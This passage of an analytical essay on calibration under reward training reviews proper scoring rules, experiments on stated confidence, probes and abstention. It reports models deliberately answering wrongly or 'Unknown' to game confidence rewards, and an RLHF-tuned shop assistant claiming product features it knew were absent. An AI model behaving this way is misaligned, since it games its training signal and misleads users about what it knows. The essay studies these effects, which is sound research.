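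The harm depends on what the wrong answer looks like. A model that writes "Unknown" with 0% confidence has in effect abstained, and the plain logarithmic reward then works like an exam with a confidence threshold of 0.648. This misleads no one, but the threshold wasn't chosen by anyone, and a user who would have found a 60% likely answer useful doesn't get one. A false date labelled 0% is worse, because a reader may overlook the label.

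### The general conditions

Tan and colleagues let the reward for correctness depend on the stated confidence as well. A right answer earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c), where f and g can be any smooth functions. They prove that wrong answers never pay, and that honest confidence is always among the best choices, exactly when three conditions hold:

- f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are equal at every c, where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g.
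- Their shared value, h(c), is never above 0.
- As c approaches 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first condition comes from requiring that small changes in c don't alter the expected reward when c = p. The second means that more confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer and never raises it for a wrong one. Together they ensure that f(c) − g(c), the extra reward for being right, is smallest near c = 0, so the third condition needs checking only there.

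Damani and colleagues' reward passes all three conditions because h(c) is −2 everywhere and f and g are both 0 at c = 0. The doubled Brier penalty fails the third condition because, at zero confidence, a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Plain right-or-wrong grading passes all three, with h(c) = 0, so passing shows only that a reward doesn't encourage wrong answers. Honesty is strictly better than every alternative if h(c) is always below 0.

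Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the exam with a threshold. In their version, the model first states its confidence c, and the examiner then draws a threshold t at random. The answer counts if c is above t, and otherwise the model is treated as having abstained. Averaging the exam score over all thresholds gives a reward that meets the three conditions. If the examiner draws t with probability density 2(1 − t), which favours low thresholds, the average is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is Damani and colleagues' reward. The two remedies therefore test the model's confidence in the same way, except that the exam uses one known threshold and the reward covers all of them.

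When all thresholds are equally likely, a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). Tan and colleagues call this the Brier-log hybrid. It passes the test even though its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence rises toward 1, so an unlimited penalty on confident errors is harmless. The plain logarithmic reward fails because it also puts an unlimited penalty on right answers given with low confidence.

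All the strictly honest schemes have the same best policy, but they penalize departures from it differently. The difference matters when a model is too small, or trained too briefly, to get its confidence exactly right. The table shows the expected loss, calculated from Tan and colleagues' formulas, for a model with p = 0.5 that states 70% or 30%. Their "Overconfidence-4" belongs to a family of schemes that are more lenient towards overconfidence.

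| Reward scheme | Loss for stating 70% | Loss for stating 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grading | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.055 | 0.032 |

Tan and colleagues order such schemes from overconfident to underconfident. Right-or-wrong grading treats both errors alike, but it is at the overconfident end because the lenient schemes approach it as they become more lenient. A developer of a medical assistant might prefer schemes at the other end, which penalize overclaiming more heavily.

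### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that combining the two goals in one reward causes problems during training, even if the same policy is best for both. The paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, makes two theoretical claims, both weaker than they first appear.

Their Proposition 4.1 is false when several responses are correct. According to the proposition, without a term that encourages variety, any policy that maximises accuracy must put all its probability on a single correct response. But if a checker accepts both "April 4" and "4 April", a model that gives each half the time earns the full reward of 1, and so does any other mixture of the two. According to the proof in the paper's appendix, every distribution over correct responses is optimal. The proof arrives at a single response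 only by considering the corners of the set of possible policies, where all the probability is on one response. Training may still drift towards a single response, but the reward doesn't force it.

A model that collapsed onto a correct response wouldn't be overconfident either, since it would be certain and right. Ma and colleagues suggest that the certainty carries over to similar questions where the same response is wrong. That generalisation is plausible but doesn't follow from the proposition.

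A simpler argument shows how right-or-wrong rewards can make a model's response probabilities a misleading measure of confidence. Suppose a model can't distinguish between certain questions, and one answer is right for 70% of them and another for 30%. If it gives the first answer 70% of the time and the second 30%, it will be right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If it always gives the first, it will be right 70% of the time. The reward therefore favours giving the first answer with probability 1, and anyone who reads that probability as confidence will find the model overconfident. The model could still state 70% confidence in words, but this reward gives it no incentive to.

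The second claim, Proposition 4.2, is about gradients, the directions in which small changes to the model improve accuracy or calibration fastest. Ma and colleagues assume that the model is overconfident on average and that its more confident responses are more often right. Under these assumptions, making right responses more probable also raises average confidence, which is already too high. They conclude that the direction that improves accuracy fastest makes calibration worse.

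Their calculation leaves out that training also raises accuracy. For example, a model might give a right response with 90% confidence half the time and a wrong one with 70% confidence the other half. Its accuracy is 50% and its average confidence is 80%, a gap of 30 points. If training moves 10 points of probability to the right response, average confidence rises to 82%. Measured against the old accuracy, the gap has grown to 32 points, which is the conflict in the proof. But accuracy is now 60%, so the true gap has shrunk to 22 points. In general, moving probability from wrong responses to right ones raises accuracy by the full amount moved, and average confidence by at most that much. If the calibration loss is the squared gap, including the rise in accuracy removes the conflict.

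Rewarding honest confidence could still interfere with accuracy because of how training assigns credit. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a correct answer given with 10% confidence receives a reward of only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If the model's other attempts at the question average more, training makes this response less likely, including its correct answer. Ma and colleagues measured lower accuracy with the combined reward, while Damani and colleagues found almost no loss on different tasks.

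Ma and colleagues propose training the two parts of a response separately. One reward, for correctness, adjusts only the reasoning and the answer, and a second adjusts only the stated confidence. In principle this prevents confidence reward hacking, because the confidence reward no longer affects the choice of answer. The second reward compares the stated confidence with the average of two values: the answer's own correctness and the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question. The share is a steadier signal, but it is the same for right and wrong attempts, so using it alone would teach the model to estimate how often it gets the question right, rather than whether this particular answer is right.

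However, the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues point out. If p = 0.3 and the model can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones, the target is about 0.65 for a right answer and 0.15 for a wrong one. The average penalty is then 0.21 for stating the honest 30%, but only 0.15 for stating 15%. The paper's theorem about honest confidence assumes a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't cover the reward the paper uses.

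### Rewards without a checker

A developer can make honest confidence the best policy by keeping the same training algorithm and replacing right-or-wrong grading with a suitable proper scoring rule. The problem is therefore what developers reward, not training by reward itself. Kalai and colleagues also treat hallucination as a product of incentives, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that it is inevitable, because a model can abstain. For a system's confidence in its own answers, this counts against the strong form of premise 3.

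All of these results require a checker that decides whether the answer was right. If the checker errs at random 20% of the time, as in the earlier example, an answer with p = 0.3 passes 38% of the time, so the model does best by stating 38%. The model learns to report honestly how likely its answer is to pass, and how well that reflects the chance of being right depends on the checker's accuracy.

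Essays, advice and disputed historical questions may have no checker, so developers often use human ratings instead. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that reward models reproduce the raters' frequent preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. A proper scoring rule can't correct this, because its guarantee assumes that the stated confidence doesn't influence the outcome. Suppose the probability that a rater approves an answer rises with its stated confidence c, as 0.3 + 0.5c. With approval in place of correctness, the expected reward in Damani and colleagues' formula becomes 0.6c. The best policy is then to claim 100% confidence every time, although the rater approves only 80% of such answers and even fewer may be true.

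Developers could train honest confidence on questions that a program can check and rely on it carrying over to other questions, but none of these theorems establishes whether it will.

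## What reward training does to calibration

Researchers can test premise 3 by measuring a model's calibration before and after reward training. The test is indirect, because a model's confidence in its own answer is different from an estimate of how reliable a source is. But if reward training could never produce a useful encoding of uncertainty, changing the reward shouldn't make a model's confidence more informative.

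### Before and after human feedback

Text prediction is trained with a logarithmic penalty, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match how often each wording occurs. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of a wording is also the probability of an answer, because the whole answer is a single token, such as "B". Suppose "B" comes next in 70% of the cases that look the same to the model, and "A" in the rest. Giving "B" a probability of 70% results in an average penalty of 0.61, while giving it 95% results in 0.93. A model can therefore become well calibrated on such questions before any reward training.

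*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes base models, which have had only this training, as reasonably well calibrated on multiple choice. It cites OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as evidence that later training damages calibration even when accuracy improves. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after it, so a loss of knowledge can't explain the loss of calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), citing OpenAI and Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), gives as a likely cause that RLHF can "collapse" a model's output distribution by piling probability onto a few responses. Its own experiments compare Llama 2 with its chat version. The base model was well calibrated on each individual phrasing of a question, while the chat model's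 answers depended more on the phrasing.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reward, because developers usually put a base model through instruction tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, before RLHF. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) measured the two stages separately and found that instruction tuning damaged calibration significantly, while three subsequent rounds of RLHF made little further difference. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports poor calibration in models trained with DPO, a method that learns from human preferences without a separate reward model, and shows that further fine-tuning reduces the error. It compares those models with their recalibrated versions, so it doesn't show which training stage caused the poor calibration.

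### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models, which stand in for human raters, contribute to overconfidence. They gave the models two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. The reward models' training data had rarely included explicit confidence scores, so this may be a by-product of a general bias toward assured wording.

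They also compared models' stated confidence before and after RLHF on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. It was spread across the scale before RLHF and concentrated near the top afterwards.

The paper's summary reports that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but the results for Llama3-8B are mixed. Across six datasets, each tested with and without written reasoning, ECE fell in nine of the 12 comparisons, while AUROC rose in six and fell in six. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy with written reasoning rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, and ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 98% to almost 100%, and ECE fell because accuracy rose more. For Mistral-7B, ECE changed by less than 0.015 on each of GSM8K, SciQ and CommonsenseQA.

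The reward model's bias harmed calibration more when Leng and colleagues asked for a confidence score in some training prompts, so that the score could earn reward. After this training, Llama3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) was higher than before RLHF in nine of the 12 comparisons.

One of their remedies removes the confidence score before the reward model sees the answer, then adjusts the reward:

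reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score for the answer alone, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 2, an answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 3.8 at 90% confidence and 2.2 at 10%. An answer that scores 1 gets 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.8 at 10%.

On CommonsenseQA, without written reasoning, this cut Llama3-8B's ECE from 0.173 under ordinary RLHF to 0.046, at about the same accuracy. The confidence scores became lower and more realistic on average, but they hardly improved at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising only from 0.582 to 0.584. The formula also isn't a proper scoring rule. The reward is linear in s, so the best policy is to claim 100% confidence whenever the answer is expected to score above average and 0% whenever it is expected to score below.

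### Paying only for right answers

In RLVR, a program checks each answer, so there is no reward model to introduce biases. Damani and colleagues used it to compare two models trained from the Qwen2.5-7B base model, one with right-or-wrong grading and the other with their calibration reward. The calibration reward subtracts the Brier penalty from the reward for a correct answer.

The training set had 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. Both relevant paragraphs were present for a third of the questions, one was missing for another third, and both were missing for the rest. To be well calibrated, a model therefore has to detect when evidence is missing and lower its confidence. This task is closer to judging information than an ordinary quiz is, although the information is incomplete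 rather than false.

After training, Damani and colleagues asked each model to state its confidence, on HotpotQA and on six datasets it hadn't trained on.

| | Base model | Right-or-wrong reward | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other tasks, accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
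| Other tasks, ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other tasks, AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The right-or-wrong reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA and raised it elsewhere. Both results fit a model whose stated confidence is always near 100%. Such a model's ECE equals its error rate, and the error rates were 37.0% on HotpotQA and 46.1% on the other tasks. Its AUROC would be 0.5, which matches the measured value. If the base model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was already about 93%, and its AUROC was barely above chance. Reward training therefore removed what little information the stated confidence had contained, and the lower ECE on HotpotQA came from better answers.

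The probabilities the model gave to its answer tokens still carried some information about correctness. On HotpotQA, they separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the stated confidence of the model trained with the calibration reward. On the other tasks they did worse, with an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.68 for the stated confidence.

The calibration reward used the same kind of training and the same checker, but it made the model's stated confidence informative. This counts against premise 3 for a model's confidence in its own answers. The prompt accounts for only part of the improvement. Asking the right-or-wrong model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its HotpotQA ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, while skipping that analysis raised the calibration-reward model's ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

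Results on maths followed the same pattern. ECE on three maths datasets was 0.39 for the base model, 0.26 after training on 15,000 problems with the right-or-wrong reward, and 0.10 after training on them with the calibration reward. On other kinds of question, ECE was 0.45, 0.49 and 0.25 respectively. Damani and colleagues also tried starting with 500 worked examples of how to analyse uncertainty. This lowered the 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

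Even the improved model was far from reliable outside its training task. Its ECE of 0.21 was large, and it sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in the distinct answers. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded 100% on unfamiliar tasks.

### The price in accuracy

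Ma and colleagues found that the calibration reward reduces accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model, on maths problems with its long-reasoning mode switched off. Under a right-or-wrong reward, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and barely varied between answers. They then compared several rewards on five sets of maths problems. Their own method, listed in the table as "separate rewards", uses one reward to train the answer and another to train the stated confidence.

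| Training | How confidence was measured | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Before reward training | Token probabilities | 49.0% | 0.311 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Calibration reward | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

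The right-or-wrong reward reduced ECE here too, by either measure of confidence. AUROC fell, from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence and from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probabilities. To show that overconfidence grew, Ma and colleagues use a variant of ECE that counts only the groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy. They report that it rose from 0.312 to 0.362, which matches their averages for token probabilities, but for stated confidence it fell from 0.426 to 0.363. The variant is also hard to interpret because the reported figures can't have come from the formula in the paper. That formula adds up only some of the terms in ECE, so the result can't be larger than ECE, yet the paper gives 0.362 alongside an ECE of 0.248.

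Their main result is a cut in ECE from 0.435, measured before any reward training, to 0.128. Training with Damani and colleagues' reward already achieves 0.139, so the case for separate rewards depends mainly on accuracy.

The size of the accuracy gap depends on what the right-or-wrong model was asked to do. The model trained with the calibration reward scored 56.5%, 3.9 points below the right-or-wrong model when that model only had to answer. When the right-or-wrong model also had to state its confidence, as it did in Damani and colleagues' experiments, it scored 57.4%, which narrows the gap to 0.9 points, the same as on HotpotQA.

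The differences on individual tests were larger than that small average. The calibration-reward model scored higher than the right-or-wrong model that stated its confidence on MATH-500, at 90.2% against 88.0%, and on both sets of AMC competition problems. It scored lower on the harder AIME competition, at 32.8% against 40.0% on the 2024 problems and 24.1% against 28.3% on the 2025 problems. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 2024 gap amounts to about two of them. The calibration-reward model also scored lower on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, at 26.7% against 32.0% on one and 24.8% against 27.8% on the other.

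Damani and colleagues found almost no loss, which could be because they tested on easier maths problems or because they started from a base model. The easier problems seem the more likely reason, because the combined reward is small for right answers given with low confidence. Ma and colleagues' own comparison fits this explanation. When they stopped separating the two rewards in their method, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258.

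### Models that learned to answer wrongly

In theory, a model trained with some rewards for honest confidence can score higher by failing on purpose. Tan and colleagues checked whether this happens in training, mostly with Qwen 2.5 (3B), an even smaller model. The table shows accuracy by difficulty on their version of HotpotQA, which has paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
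| Right or wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Calibration reward (right or wrong, minus Brier penalty) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right or wrong, minus doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right or wrong, minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier penalty alone, the model stopped giving right answers. When the penalty was doubled, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this difference, because failing on purpose increases the reward only when the chance of success is low. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Scaling down the logarithmic penalty, so that failing no longer increased the reward over the usual range of confidences, restored accuracy to 62.7%, 42.0% and 20.9%.

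The theory was less accurate about how far the gaming would go. Of the two maths datasets, doubling the penalty changed accuracy by less than half a point on BigMath but cut it to almost zero at every difficulty level on DeepMath-103K. A model following the best policy would have kept answering any question it had more than an even chance of getting right. There must have been many of these, since the right-or-wrong model scored 53% on the easy questions, so training seems to have taught the model to give up in general.

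Even a reward that gives a model no incentive to answer wrongly can lower its accuracy. Training with the Brier-log hybrid, one such reward, produced 33% accuracy on DeepMath's easy questions, compared with 53% for right-or-wrong grading. Damani and colleagues' reward lowered accuracy on DeepMath by only 1.4 to 2.1 points, depending on difficulty.

Tan and colleagues also tested their ordering of rewards from overconfident to underconfident. Across the datasets and three small models, rewards nearer the overconfident end generally produced greater overconfidence, and right-or-wrong grading produced the most. The exception was Qwen 3 (4B) on DeepMath, where many answers had an invalid format.

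### Training on several answers at once

A model that always gives only its best guess may omit the alternatives it considered. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list three different answers in one response, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty over the three.

Right-or-wrong training on single answers narrowed the range of answers. On DDXPlus, a medical dataset in which several diagnoses can fit the same symptoms, 30 responses from a single-answer model contained about four distinct diagnoses on average. Ten responses from a model that gave three answers at a time contained about eight. However, the first diagnosis on the three-answer model's list was right only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model.

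The effect on calibration varied by task. The table gives the ECE of the top answer.

| Training | Medical diagnosis | HotpotQA | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, right or wrong | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| One answer, calibration reward | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Three answers, right or wrong | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Three answers, calibration reward | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The single-answer calibration reward worked on other tasks but barely helped on programming. On HotpotQA, listing three answers made calibration worse than giving one. Puri and colleagues traced this to the model's tendency to make its three confidences add up to 100%, as in 40%, 30% and 30%. The questions were so hard that the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time, so the total should usually have been much lower. The reward penalised this tendency, but it persisted through training, probably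 because the model tried lower totals too rarely to learn that they earned a higher reward.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence often failed to track how much its sampled answers agreed in meaning. Its method samples a group of answers to each question and gives right answers extra reward for agreeing with the others, and wrong answers extra reward for disagreeing. Agreement can then replace stated numbers as the confidence signal, though a user would have to sample several answers to see it.

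### A judge in place of an answer key

All the maths and HotpotQA experiments above needed known correct answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, replaced the answer key with a judge, a 26-billion-parameter model that reads a solution and estimates the probability that its final answer is correct. They asked the judge each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any effect of the order. They then adjusted the judge's probabilities using 1,024 marked solutions from other models, and used the adjusted probabilities as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B on maths.

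Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when training used the answer key and 72.8% when it used random rewards. Over the 25,600 solutions that the small model produced during training, the judge's ECE was 0.074. A judge that used the same underlying model's ordinary token probabilities had an ECE of 0.141. Training with the better-calibrated judge didn't clearly produce a better model, since the 1.3-point gap between the two trained models is within the noise.

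These figures describe the judge's calibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor never asked the trained model how confident it was, and the reward didn't encourage it to report its confidence accurately. A calibrated judge could in principle replace the checker in Damani and colleagues' formula, so that models could be trained to report their confidence accurately on questions without an answer key. The judge would have to stay calibrated on difficult material, and this one didn't. On problems that the small model mostly failed, the judge gave solutions an average 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were. On programming tasks, 74% of the solutions it rated above 90% were right. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, which built the judge, and they ran each training condition only once.

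### From small open models to commercial ones

The experiments that change only the reward use models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. A reward that doesn't depend on stated confidence creates the same incentives in a model of any size. But the size of the effects could differ a great deal, because a larger model may start with better estimates of how likely its answers are to be right. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability.

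Measured calibration also depends on how researchers read a model's confidence. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that models trained with RLHF were better calibrated in their stated confidence than in their token probabilities. A drop in calibration measured from token probabilities, as in multiple-choice tests, may therefore overstate the drop that chatbot users experience. Damani and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of whether models decline questions they can't answer, which found that training for reasoning often made models worse at declining such questions.

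Recent figures for commercial models are less informative about reward training. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) measured the stated confidence of two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, on text-rating tasks. ECE was 0.329 and 0.270 on Humicroedit, a humour dataset, and 0.624 and 0.446 on one of the emotion scales in EmoBank. These errors are large, but the right answers are human judgements of tone, and there are no figures from before reward training to compare them with. Rescaling the confidences using labelled examples cut the Humicroedit errors to 0.031 and 0.008. The Brier scores remained at about 0.23, close to the 0.25 that a model would get by stating 50% every time, so even the rescaled confidences did little to help a user tell right ratings from wrong ones.

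## Having an estimate, stating it and acting on it

In the model that Damani and colleagues trained only for right answers, the token probabilities apparently contained information about the model's accuracy that its stated confidence didn't convey. Premises 1 and 4 are about what a system encodes, so poor stated confidence doesn't settle them. Testing them means looking for an estimate outside the model's stated confidence, then checking whether that estimate affects what the model does.

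### Three places to look for confidence

We can look for a model's estimate of reliability in its answers. Token probabilities and agreement between samples both measure how strongly the model favours an answer, but agreement exists only across many runs, and someone outside the model has to count it. Agreement also misses errors that the model repeats consistently. For example, a model that has confused the *Prison Break* finale with the premiere may answer "May 30" in all ten samples.

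Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes to produce its next token. Researchers record them for many answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether an answer is right. If the probe succeeds on new answers, the activations contain information about correctness.

Stated confidence is usually all that a user sees. It depends on what training has taught the model to say, as well as on any estimate the model has.

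Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, compared stated confidence with both measures taken from answers. These are their results for Llama3-8B-Instruct:

| Source of confidence | GSM8K (school maths) ECE | GSM8K AUROC | Natural Questions ECE | Natural Questions AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.146 | 0.636 | 0.282 | 0.613 |
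| Token probabilities | 0.056 | 0.694 | 0.548 | 0.520 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.054 | 0.891 | 0.140 | 0.745 |

For GPT-4o on GSM8K, agreement between sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.663 for stated confidence. A user who relies on stated confidence therefore gets less information than agreement would provide. But a model's answers can also disagree because the question is ambiguous, rather than because the model doesn't know the answer. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model answered Robert Borden in some samples and Arthur Meighen in others, and both held the office that year.

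### What probes find

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probed models that write out long reasoning and often reach several provisional answers. They split the reasoning wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new attempt, and had another model mark each provisional answer right or wrong. The probes then predicted those marks from the reasoning model's activations at the end of each attempt, often using only a weighted sum of the activations.

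Across six models and four datasets, the probes' ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. The best AUROC was above 0.9, for a 32-billion-parameter model on the AIME maths competition. The table shows how well probes for a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, transferred to new tasks, including competition problems (MATH) and logic puzzles (KnowLogic).

| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset: AUROC | ECE | Trained on MATH: AUROC | ECE |
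|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| AIME | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| KnowLogic | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

On AIME, the MATH probe still ranked answers fairly well, but its percentages were badly off. This is probably because about 77% of this model's provisional answers were right on MATH, against 35% on AIME, so the probe had learned to assign high probabilities. A probe trained on KnowLogic showed an even sharper contrast between ranking and calibration on AIME, with an AUROC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.31.

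The probes' accuracy is also easy to misread because such a high share of the answers were right. On MATH, it peaked at 79%, hardly better than calling every answer right. The AUROC of 0.84 is much better evidence that the probes can tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues could also predict correctness partway through an attempt, before the model had written its provisional answer, though these early predictions may partly reflect how hard the problem is.

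These results provide little evidence about reward training, because only one of the six models, QwQ-32B, learned to reason by reinforcement learning. Its probes had ECEs between 0.03 and 0.13. The others learned by imitating another model's reasoning. A probe on an ordinary Llama model did much worse, but that model also wrote much shorter reasoning, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly before it wrote anything. They asked the model whether it could answer accurately and measured the probability of "Yes", both at the output and at earlier layers, without training a probe. With the small model Phi-3, the predictions had an AUROC of about 0.65 on TriviaQA and 0.61 on science questions. These predictions are weak, but they come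 early enough to be used in deciding whether to search for more information.

Chen and colleagues cite Gottesman and Geva, who in 2024 trained a small probe to estimate how much a model knows about specific entities, such as people, places or things. Such a probe could distinguish a familiar actor from an obscure one, but finding the signal doesn't reveal the circuit, if there is one, that turns it into an answer or a refusal.

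### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe may extract information that the model never uses. A researcher can similarly infer past rainfall from tree rings, but the tree doesn't use that information to grow. A probe is also trained with labels showing which answers were correct, which the model didn't have, and it may combine activations in a way that the model never does.

Zhang and colleagues' results give this objection some support. They stopped R1-Distill-Llama-8B as soon as the probe gave a provisional answer at least a 90% chance of being right. Accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6%, and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. A threshold of 85% cut tokens by about 24%, with accuracy at 88.2%. The model had evidently kept checking answers after its activations indicated they were probably right. However, if training rewards right answers regardless of length, the model has little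 incentive to stop early, so the extra checking doesn't prove that it can't use the information.

A better test is to alter the activations and see whether behaviour changes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports such a test by researchers at Google DeepMind. They first gave models 1,000 hard factual questions with four options and measured the models' confidence. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and falsely warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer.

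GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence predicted which ones far better than question difficulty, topic or the availability of relevant documents did. It was about equally likely to answer or abstain at 77% confidence. The researchers measured confidence before they introduced the option to abstain, so the decision to abstain couldn't have affected the measurement.

The causal test used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations the researchers could change. They averaged its activations over 25 questions where it strongly preferred answering to abstaining, and over 25 where the preference was weak. It had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference between the averages couldn't simply reflect whether its answers were right. Without any change to its activations, the model abstained on 28.2% of new questions. Adding the difference to its activations cut abstention to 7.0%, and subtracting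 it raised abstention to 66.5%.

The internal activations did affect behaviour, but the altered quantity may not be confidence alone. The researchers chose the 50 questions partly by how probable abstaining was, so the difference could include a tendency to pick the fifth option. Their estimate that 67% of the effect came through a shift in confidence has the same problem, because they counted a fall in the probability of abstaining as part of that shift, and this is very close to the behaviour they wanted to explain.

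The evidence for an estimate separate from the answer probabilities is also indirect. In a separate step, the researchers showed each model its own answer and asked how likely it was to be right. This stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the answer probabilities did, but it improved predictions of abstention in all four models. A probe on Gemma's activations just before it answered could recover much of both the stated confidence and the answer probabilities. The probe's AUROC for correctness was 0.59, against 0.62 for the answer probabilities, so it didn't find better information about correctness than those probabilities already gave.

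### When claims stop following beliefs

A model might report its confidence badly because training has changed what it claims without changing what it believes. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated shop. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard to its truth.

An assistant helped a customer who wanted a product with a particular feature. In different versions of the task, the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature, knew that it lacked it, or didn't know either way. The researchers used another model to classify the assistant's claims before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

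| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after | Expressed uncertainty, before | Expressed uncertainty, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

The middle row is the most relevant here. When the assistant had no information, it usually said so before RLHF but seldom did afterwards.

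To compare claims with beliefs, Liang and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same facts and took the probability of its answer as its belief, p. They recorded each claim, y, as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that they are nearly unrelated. A consistent liar also scores near 0, because the lies depend on the beliefs, and the sign of r distinguishes the two cases. After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355.

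The index can rise because a model is indifferent to the truth or because it has lowered its standard for making a claim. Suppose a model assigns four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it calls the first two true and the others false, the index is 0.01. If it calls the first three true, the index rises to 0.35, even though the model still bases its claims on its beliefs and has only moved its cutoff to between 0.1 and 0.2. A lower standard may partly explain the shop results, because even after RLHF the assistant claimed the feature most often when it was present and least often when it was absent.

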